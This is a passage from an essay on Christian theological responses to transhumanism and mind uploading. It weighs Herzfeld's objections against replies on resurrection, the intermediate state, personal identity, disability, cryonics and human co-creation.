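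She also finds something "massively narcissistic" in transhumanism, and asks what is so great about her mind that a machine should preserve it forever. The charge does not fit everyone, because Moravec wanted to stop knowledge from disappearing, Kurzweil wants his father back, and someone else might want uploading mainly for a dying husband or child.

Her last moral objection is that promises of future technology distract us from healing the sick and comforting the grieving now. Critics of religion have long said the same about heaven. A Christian can reply that waiting for the resurrection takes no money from hospitals, while uploading would need a vast research programme. But research on mapping brains might also help people with brain diseases.

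Herzfeld agrees with Kurzweil that death is an enemy but disagrees with him about who can defeat it. Her encyclopedia article says that Christianity has traditionally expected believers to bear suffering patiently and not to fear death, as Jesus bore the cross. Yet Paul calls death "the last enemy", and Herzfeld calls it "the ultimate enemy". Bjork, in *Will Transhumanism Solve Death?*, also objects to treating death as a technical problem, because he finds in the Bible a different account of why we die and a judgement to come.

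### Souls without bodies

Herzfeld complains that many Christians are "functional dualists" who profess the resurrection of the body on Sunday but talk as if their souls will go to heaven as soon as they die. She told the Beatrice Institute that a disembodied existence in heaven "is not what Christianity teaches".

The final Christian hope is bodily resurrection, but most churches also teach that the soul survives in the meantime. Catholics, Orthodox Christians and traditional Protestants have generally believed in an intermediate state, in which the souls of the dead are conscious and wait for their bodies. They point to Jesus's promise on the cross that the thief beside him would be in paradise that day. In 1336 Pope Benedict XII made it Catholic doctrine that the souls of the blessed see God before the resurrection. If a soul can see God without a body, Christians cannot easily object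 to uploading by arguing that nothing of us could exist apart from our bodies.

Aquinas offers the best reply. He believed that the soul survives death but denied that a soul alone is a person, any more than a hand is. "My soul is not I," he wrote in his commentary on 1 Corinthians. A soul without its body is incomplete, and God keeps it in existence until the resurrection makes the person whole. Christians who believe in this intermediate state expect it to end in bodily resurrection, whereas uploaders would leave the living body behind for good. This reply preserves Herzfeld's preference for resurrection, but it means that something essential to us can survive without a body, which brings Christianity closer to dualism than she allows.

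Other Christians reject the intermediate state or leave the question open. Some in the sixteenth century believed in "soul sleep", an unconscious wait for the resurrection. When Miles asks about it, Polkinghorne answers, "Wait and see." Andrew Sloane, a theologian at Morling College in Australia, thinks that human beings are wholly physical and doubts that an intermediate state exists. He still considers whether a Christian could treat uploading as a technological version of one. He argues that it would be a poor substitute, because in the traditional teaching God judges the dead and the blessed enjoy God's presence. In a virtual world, the designers would decide how people fared, and God would be no more present than on earth.

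### The pattern that God remembers

Polkinghorne presents a harder problem for Herzfeld, because he defends resurrection with an argument very like Kurzweil's. The atoms in our bodies keep changing, he tells Miles, so the pattern they form must be what makes someone the same person. Closer To Truth's *Polkinghorne's Dual-Aspect Monism* summarises his view of the soul as an "information-bearing pattern". The pattern cannot survive death by itself, just as a picture cannot survive burning. But God remembers it and "will re-embody it", in words that the philosopher John Hick quotes in *Extract John Hick on Resurrection* (2016).

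Polkinghorne's view would be patternism if a hard disk took the place of God's memory. Unlike Kurzweil, he expects God to give the pattern a new body in a new creation. He also rejects the idea that we are "ghostly beings" who need to shed our bodies. But he agrees with Kurzweil that the right pattern makes someone the same person. If Herzfeld is right that a person is more than information, her argument may count against Polkinghorne's account of resurrection as well as uploading. If Polkinghorne is right, she needs a different objection to uploading. Edwards (2025), a theologian at Oxford, also sees less conflict here, and explores the argument that the science of information need not threaten belief in an embodied soul or the hope of immortality.

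Polkinghorne's view also invites the objection that a resurrected person would be a copy. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen illustrated the problem in 1978 with a story about monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They admit that it burned in 457 but say that God re-created it the next year. Van Inwagen replies that God could make a perfect duplicate, but it would not be the same manuscript, because Augustine never wrote on the duplicate. By the same reasoning, a body that God made from memory would not be the one that died, and God could make two such bodies. Peters adds to the difficulty by insisting that death is "total", body and soul together, so nothing is left to connect the dead person with the risen one.

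Van Inwagen suggested that God might secretly preserve each person's corpse, or perhaps just the brain, and leave a likeness in its place. The risen body would then really be the old one, but every funeral would involve a deception. Aquinas has a neater solution. If the soul survives, it connects the dead person with the risen one, and whatever matter God joins to it becomes that person's body. There could not be two copies of the person, because each person has only one soul. The intermediate state, which seemed to be a problem for Herzfeld's argument, would therefore answer the copy objection, but Herzfeld makes little use of it. She told Christianity Today that Christians are wrong to think of the soul as being for the afterlife, and that it matters most as our connection with God in this life.

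A believer could instead reply that God is faithful and would never make two of anyone. A company that ran uploaded minds could promise the same, but it might break its promise or go bankrupt. Making only one replica still doesn't show that the replica is the original person. Closer To Truth lists a related criticism of Polkinghorne, that having the same pattern may not be enough to make someone the same person. God, however, would know whether the woman in the new creation was the one who had died, while the engineers running her scan could only ask her. If there is any way to bring her back, an all-powerful God could use it, and she would not need to understand it beforehand. This gives believers a reason to trust resurrection more than uploading, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that God exists.

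### Whose minds would be welcome

Sloane asks what uploading would offer people with severe intellectual disabilities. He imagines a child whose brain was starved of oxygen at birth and who never learned to speak or make plans. Such a child knows other people mainly through touch, as they wash, feed and hold her. If she were uploaded with her present abilities, she would be lost in a virtual world. Sloane also doubts that anyone would let her in, since medicine already favours the rich and transhumanists prize the abilities she lacks.

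Sloane's other example is his brother Alisdair, who suffered a serious brain injury when he fell off his bicycle in 1972, when he was eight. Alisdair struggled to form new memories and could read only very simple texts. He died shortly before he turned eighteen. A faithful upload would have kept these difficulties and put him in an unfamiliar world. If his mind were repaired first, someone would have to decide which abilities he ought to have, and Sloane fears that they would make him into their idea of a normal person.

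Sloane admits that Christians face a similar problem. When Alisdair died, Sloane took comfort in believing that God had healed him. Some theologians of disability object that this kind of hope treats disabled people as defective. Amos Yong, for example, finds it hard to imagine how someone with Down's syndrome could be the same person without the extra chromosome. If Yong is right, healing someone with Down's syndrome would mean replacing them with a different person.

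Sloane answers by returning to the wounds of Jesus. Some theologians read them as open wounds and infer that disabilities can remain in the resurrection. Sloane thinks open wounds are medically incompatible with the Gospels, because nails through the wrists and feet would have made it very hard to break bread or walk, and a spear in the chest would probably have collapsed a lung. He reasons that the risen Jesus must have had scars, and concludes that God will heal disabilities but preserve the marks they have left on people's lives, so that others still know them as themselves. He compares this to ending injustice, which does not require getting rid of its victims or forgetting what happened to them.

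A defender of uploading could borrow much of this answer. If God can heal Alisdair without replacing him, repairing an uploaded mind need not replace it either, as long as it keeps its history. Sloane would still trust God more than a software designer to decide what counts as healing. Sloane's worry about access is harder for defenders of uploading to answer, because Christians do not think anyone needs money or a working memory for God to raise them. Alisdair also died in 1982 with no scan of his brain, so uploading could offer him nothing unless Moravec or Tipler is right about simulating the past.

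## How other theologians have answered

The journal *Theology and Science* followed Herzfeld's 2016 essay with short replies by Brian Patrick Green and Braden Molhoek. Few of the theologians who welcome transhumanism have engaged with her so directly. Calvin Mercer cites her as an ally, and James McBride makes his case without discussing her. Micah Redding, Ronald Cole-Turner and Ilia Delio wrote chapters that appear with hers in *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (edited by Gouw, Green and Peters, 2022), but they argue for their own positions rather than against hers. Several of these writers want a risen body as much as she does, and disagree with her mainly about what it could be made of and how much of the work God leaves to us.

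### Adventure and sensuality

Green, a Catholic, directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center. *A Response to Noreen Herzfeld* (Green, 2016) calls her essay "excellent and thought-provoking", then discusses metaphysics, death and the future. Herzfeld says that mind and body belong together but says little about what joins them. Green's hylomorphism fills this gap by treating the soul as the form of the whole body. On this view, the soul is at work in digestion and growth as well as in thought, so a scan of the brain's wiring would record only part of what the soul does.

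When discussing the future, Green draws on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that a civilisation needs adventure to stay alive and decays when people only repeat what earlier generations achieved. In *A Response to Noreen Herzfeld*, Green also urges Christians to follow Jesus and to avoid both fear of the future and "mimetic rivalry", the critic René Girard's term for the conflict that breaks out when people learn what to want by copying one another. Whitehead's concern about too little ambition is a useful counterweight to Niebuhr, who worried about too much.

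Green has a taste for adventure, but he is not a transhumanist. In 2016 Sandra Ham discussed him alongside Cole-Turner and the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon in a commentary on Christian transhumanism. Green (2022) answered that she had misunderstood him in *Green Responds to Ham on Christianity and Transhumanism*. Green (2022) also stated his position in the subtitle of *A Roman Catholic view*, "Technological progress? Yes. Transhumanism? No."

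Molhoek replied in *Sensuality and altering anthropology in artificial intelligence and transhumanism* (2016). "Sensuality" probably has Niebuhr's meaning here, the counterpart to pride in which people escape the burden of freedom by losing themselves in pleasure or distraction. Herzfeld mostly accuses transhumanists of pride, but she has noticed sensuality too. She told Patheos that transhumanists want to turn us into ghosts, whereas her students, "shambling mindlessly across campus" with their eyes on their phones, look more like zombies.

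Ten years later, in another response to Green, Molhoek (2026) returned to theological anthropology, the doctrine of what a human being is, and asked whether virtue could help define how much change would produce a new form of humanity. This differs from Herzfeld's question of whether the person in the computer is the one who went into the scanner, because someone might survive but no longer be human. If virtue were the test, an uploaded woman who was still patient and generous might count as human, although Herzfeld would say that a human mind needs a human body.

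### Frozen heads and living brains

Mercer lists Herzfeld among the theologians who agree that persons are embodied. The Christian Transhumanist Association, which Redding founded, also agrees. According to the *Zygon* *Introduction*, it affirms the renewal of the body and has no role for a "fleshless future". Herzfeld's charge of neo-Cartesian dualism therefore fits Moravec much better than it fits the main organisation of Christian transhumanists. But some theologians who insist on embodiment do not require the body to be biological.

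Mercer, who teaches religious studies at East Carolina University, approaches the question through cryonics. Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, preserves its members with a solution that keeps ice from forming in the brain. Some members have chosen to preserve only their heads, hoping doctors will one day be able to grow them new bodies. Mercer uses cryonics as a thought experiment to see whether Christian doctrine can accommodate such possibilities, without defending the science.

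Alcor would like people to think of a revived cryonics patient as someone waking from a coma. If doctors simply cured a patient's cancer and sent her home, Mercer thinks Lazarus would be a closer comparison. But he expects any revival to be so far in the future that doctors could give her a much better body, perhaps a robotic one. She would have a body, though a radically different one, and would still be the same person. Mercer finds these same features in Paul's account of resurrection, so he thinks a Christian could see her revival as a technological expression of it. He even wonders whether her time in the freezer might correspond to the intermediate state between death and resurrection.

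Mercer answers the objection that a robotic body is made of the wrong material by saying that Paul's "spiritual body" is not ordinary flesh either. The risen Jesus came through closed doors and vanished from sight. Mercer argues that anyone who accepts that body but rejects a robotic one needs to explain the difference.

Paul's remark that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God supports Mercer's argument, but Luke's Gospel does not. Mercer quotes the scene in which Jesus tells his frightened disciples that a ghost does not have "flesh and bones as you see that I have". Herzfeld relies on such Gospel stories, and she could add that the plant in Paul's analogy grows from a seed, while a robotic body would be made in a factory. She accepts, however, that the risen Jesus had "a somewhat different" body, and she does not say how different a body could be and still count as resurrected.

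Herzfeld edited the journal issue in which Mercer's article appeared. In *Religion and the New Technologies*, Herzfeld (2017) introduces the article and says that Mercer asks whether cryonics is "a perversion of the Christian hope in the Resurrection". Mercer thinks it need not be. Herzfeld does not give her own answer there.

In *Where, O Death, Is Your Sting?*, McBride (2022) shares Herzfeld's practical doubts about uploading. McBride, who teaches at New York University, would rather keep the living brain and connect it to a robotic body, partly because preserving a brain for scanning kills its owner. In a small precedent, the British researcher Kevin Warwick grew rat brain cells over a set of electrodes and linked them to a mobile robot, which learned to stop and turn instead of running into walls.

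McBride notes that the disciples on the road to Emmaus failed to recognise the risen Jesus. He infers that a risen body need not look like the old one, and he doubts that it must be made of the same substance. It must be physical, but a robot that engineers can repair indefinitely would meet that requirement. One might object that nobody has risen from the dead, since the patient's brain never dies. McBride replies, following the theologian John Caputo, that Paul expected Jesus to return within his own lifetime and give living believers immortal bodies. This is a good reason to think a person could receive such a body without dying first. But Paul says the dead will be raised and the living changed, so McBride's patient would be better described as changed than as raised.

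Herzfeld's puzzle about two copies does not affect McBride's proposal, because there is only one brain. But her argument about guts and hormones still applies, since the brain would lose the signals it had received all its life unless the robot imitated them. McBride also accepts a label that Herzfeld uses as a criticism, saying that a "Cartesian dualist view of brain and body" would suit transhumanist theology. He attributes such a view to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that a person needs a body but not any particular one. Baker, however, offered her theory as an alternative to dualism. She thought that human persons are wholly material but not identical to the bodies that constitute them. McBride could give up Cartesian dualism and keep most of his argument.

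A new body, whether robotic or biological, answers the objection that uploaders want to live without one, but not Herzfeld's objection to "do it yourself" salvation, because engineers would have made the body and its owner would depend on them for repairs. McBride welcomes this and hopes that science will let people "realize the kerygmatic promise of immortality", the promise that the early Christians preached. He warns that Christians who reject the prospect may be hastening the end of their religion.

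### The created co-creator

Christians who defend such projects often appeal to Philip Hefner, an American Lutheran theologian who described human beings in *The Human Factor* (1993) as God's "created co-creator". We are created because we are part of nature and did not make ourselves, and we are co-creators because God has given us the freedom to help carry creation forward, including by inventing things. In her encyclopedia article, Herzfeld gives the example of a new vaccine, where God's purpose is to heal and human creativity provides the means. She reports that some theologians think "co-creator" comes dangerously close to claiming equality with God, but she does not reject the idea herself. She subtitled her 2009 book on technology *Remaining Human in a Co-Created World*.

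In the journal issue that Herzfeld edited, Ted Peters combined Hefner's idea with her relational reading of the image of God. He argued that people are creative because a creative God made them, but that they must always think about what they create in terms of their relationships with God, themselves and the world. He used this argument to support gene editing that improves human health. Under the same test, some kinds of enhancement could be acceptable and others not, depending on how they affected the people involved.

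Redding, a software developer, told Peters in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023) that Hefner's idea is "exactly right". He points out that Christians have always used technology, from hospitals to the printing press. Even communion depends on farming. This is a good reply to anyone who contrasts technology with the sacraments, but it does not answer Herzfeld's point that worshippers need to taste the bread. Redding does not want to get rid of tasting, however. His association hopes that technology, "coupled with following Christ", will help people become "more human", and Peters notes that it chose that phrase over "posthuman".

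The association also speaks of "participating with God" in the renewal of the world, which is different from people renewing it on their own. Mercer similarly says that God can work through radical technologies just as God works through the hands of an oncologist. Herzfeld doesn't object to oncology, so to reject Mercer's extension of the argument, she needs a reason why God would work through people to cure a cancer but not to defeat death.

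Herzfeld could use the resurrection of Jesus to distinguish what medicine can do from what only God can do. When Jesus brought Lazarus back to ordinary life, he told the bystanders to move the stone and unwrap the grave clothes, but nobody helped God raise Jesus. A Christian could therefore see medicine as a way God works and still expect the final resurrection from God alone. Herzfeld's appeal to Easter gives little guidance on the many cases in between, including much longer lives and artificial bodies.

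Cole-Turner, of Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, thinks Christians should not leave the word "transhumanism" to secular writers. Mercer reports that Cole-Turner traces it to *trasumanar*, a verb Dante invented in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human. Cole-Turner argues that Christians must claim the word "and own it as their own" because transformation is at the heart of the gospel. He denies that Christian transhumanism is "an accommodation to our age".

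Dante's poem supports both sides. The pilgrim rises through heaven because God's light lifts him, not because he transforms himself, and Dante says that only grace can give anyone else the experience. This gives Herzfeld a strong contrast with uploading. Yet Dante also compares the pilgrim's change to that of Glaucus, a fisherman in Ovid who became a sea god by eating a herb, which sounds more like taking an enhancement drug. Cole-Turner seems to want to keep a role for grace. McCormick Theological Seminary's announcement of one of his talks, *Who Needs a Resurrection When We Have Technology?*, includes the question of how people can live in hope of "gracious transformation" when technological enhancement surrounds them.

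Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, draws on Teilhard de Chardin instead. Teilhard believed evolution draws things together into more complex and more conscious wholes. He expected human minds to converge in the same way until they were united in Christ at the Omega Point. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020), Delio presents artificial intelligence and the internet as means to this convergence. If God creates through evolution, which joins simpler things into richer ones, a technology that joins minds could be part of creation rather than a rebellion against it.

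Much of Herzfeld's criticism of uploaders, including her complaints about narcissism and cheating death, does not apply to Teilhard's view. Delio has distinguished his "ultrahumanism" from transhumanism because Teilhard hoped for a deeper union among people rather than for technology to keep individuals alive. As Herzfeld notes, Teilhard never suggested that we would not die. He thought our minds would become part of a larger whole that outlasts our bodies, and that we would remain individuals within it.

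Herzfeld has a better objection in Niebuhr, who denied that history could complete itself. Peters makes a similar argument in Patheos, where he says that nothing in evolution guarantees progress and that we are as likely to destroy ourselves as to reach utopia. He is criticising secular transhumanists, but Delio faces the same difficulty if she relies on evolution alone. She can answer that God is drawing evolution towards its end. She would then be trusting God for the outcome, much as Herzfeld does, but expecting it to come through history.

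The most recent statement of the Christian transhumanist case is a chapter of *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian organisation for Christianity and science. The chapter argues that transhumanism and Christianity need each other. It calls key transhumanist concepts "congruent with the Gospel" and urges the two to "cooperate and converge". The ten authors, who include Sloane and the vice president of Redding's association, Jonathan Gunnell, did not reach a consensus.

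Herzfeld could readily agree that transhumanists need Christianity, since she thinks they have left out sin and God. The claim that Christianity needs transhumanism is much harder to defend, because Christians preached the resurrection for nineteen centuries before anyone proposed mind uploading, and they built hospitals without a theory of enhancement.

Peters (2020), in *Ted Peters*, calls himself a "transhumanist sympathizer" with "a critical eye". Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, prefers the term "Transhumanist Christianity" because it makes Christianity the noun. Theologians could then examine each technology and accept only what suits the Christian mission. He rejects cybernetic immortality, and cites Herzfeld for the view that disembodied human life is neither feasible nor desirable.

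### Too proud or too timid

Redding thinks modern people want too little. He quotes G. K. Chesterton, who wrote that we are often "too weak to desire that undying vigour" and called it blasphemous to believe that one can have too much of a good thing, because that belief would ruin heaven as well. This is an effective reply to Herzfeld's question of why she should "continue too long on this earth". Someone who hopes to live for ever cannot think that a long life is bad in itself. Herzfeld would have to object specifically to a long life "on this earth", where food and houses are scarce and people go on hurting one another.

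Green draws the line between healing and pride in a different place. In *Transhumanism and Roman Catholicism*, Green (2015) argues that the Catholic Church does not oppose life extension in practice or in principle. He worries instead that material immortality is highly improbable, that the benefits would be unjustly shared, and that utopian movements are dangerous. In *Defying Death*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, he says there is "nothing wrong with extending human life" but describes the movement to abolish death through technology as an attempt to remake the world without God.

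On this account, the wrong lies in trying to do without God, not in living a long time. Redding, who prays and expects God to renew creation, would not be guilty of it. Herzfeld is less definite. She hopes for "a reasonably long life" for herself and the people she loves, and she wants Christians to heal the sick, but she does not say when healing an old person becomes cheating death. If a treatment for ageing prevented cancer and dementia, her call to heal would be a reason to support it, and her concern for future generations might be a reason to oppose it.

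Mercer acknowledges that his comparison leaves out a lot. In the new creation there will be no sin, whereas enhanced people might do more harm than we can. He suggests that technology might one day improve people morally, but admits that relying on it to save us from our fallen nature is "something of a reach". Herzfeld reports a further objection from the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond, that infusing people with morality would impair their freedom and remove the need to grow in virtue over a lifetime. Mercer also concedes that cryonics has no equivalent of the last judgement. He expects future medicine to keep reversing decay, with cryonics as a backup, whereas Paul promised a body that would not decay.

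Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, believed that the living owe their lives to the dead and should use science to bring back all their ancestors. He thought God wanted to raise the dead through human work. Dumsday, in *Sergius Bulgakov’s Critique of N. F. Fedorov’s Technologized Resurrection*, describes this as a radical Christian transhumanism. It would be hard to call Fedorov narcissistic, since he wanted immortality for his ancestors. The theologian Sergius Bulgakov nevertheless criticised the plan in *Unfading Light* (1917), and his objection would apply however humble the scientists were. He held that resurrection, like birth, is a creative act of God, so science might revive a corpse but could not raise the dead.
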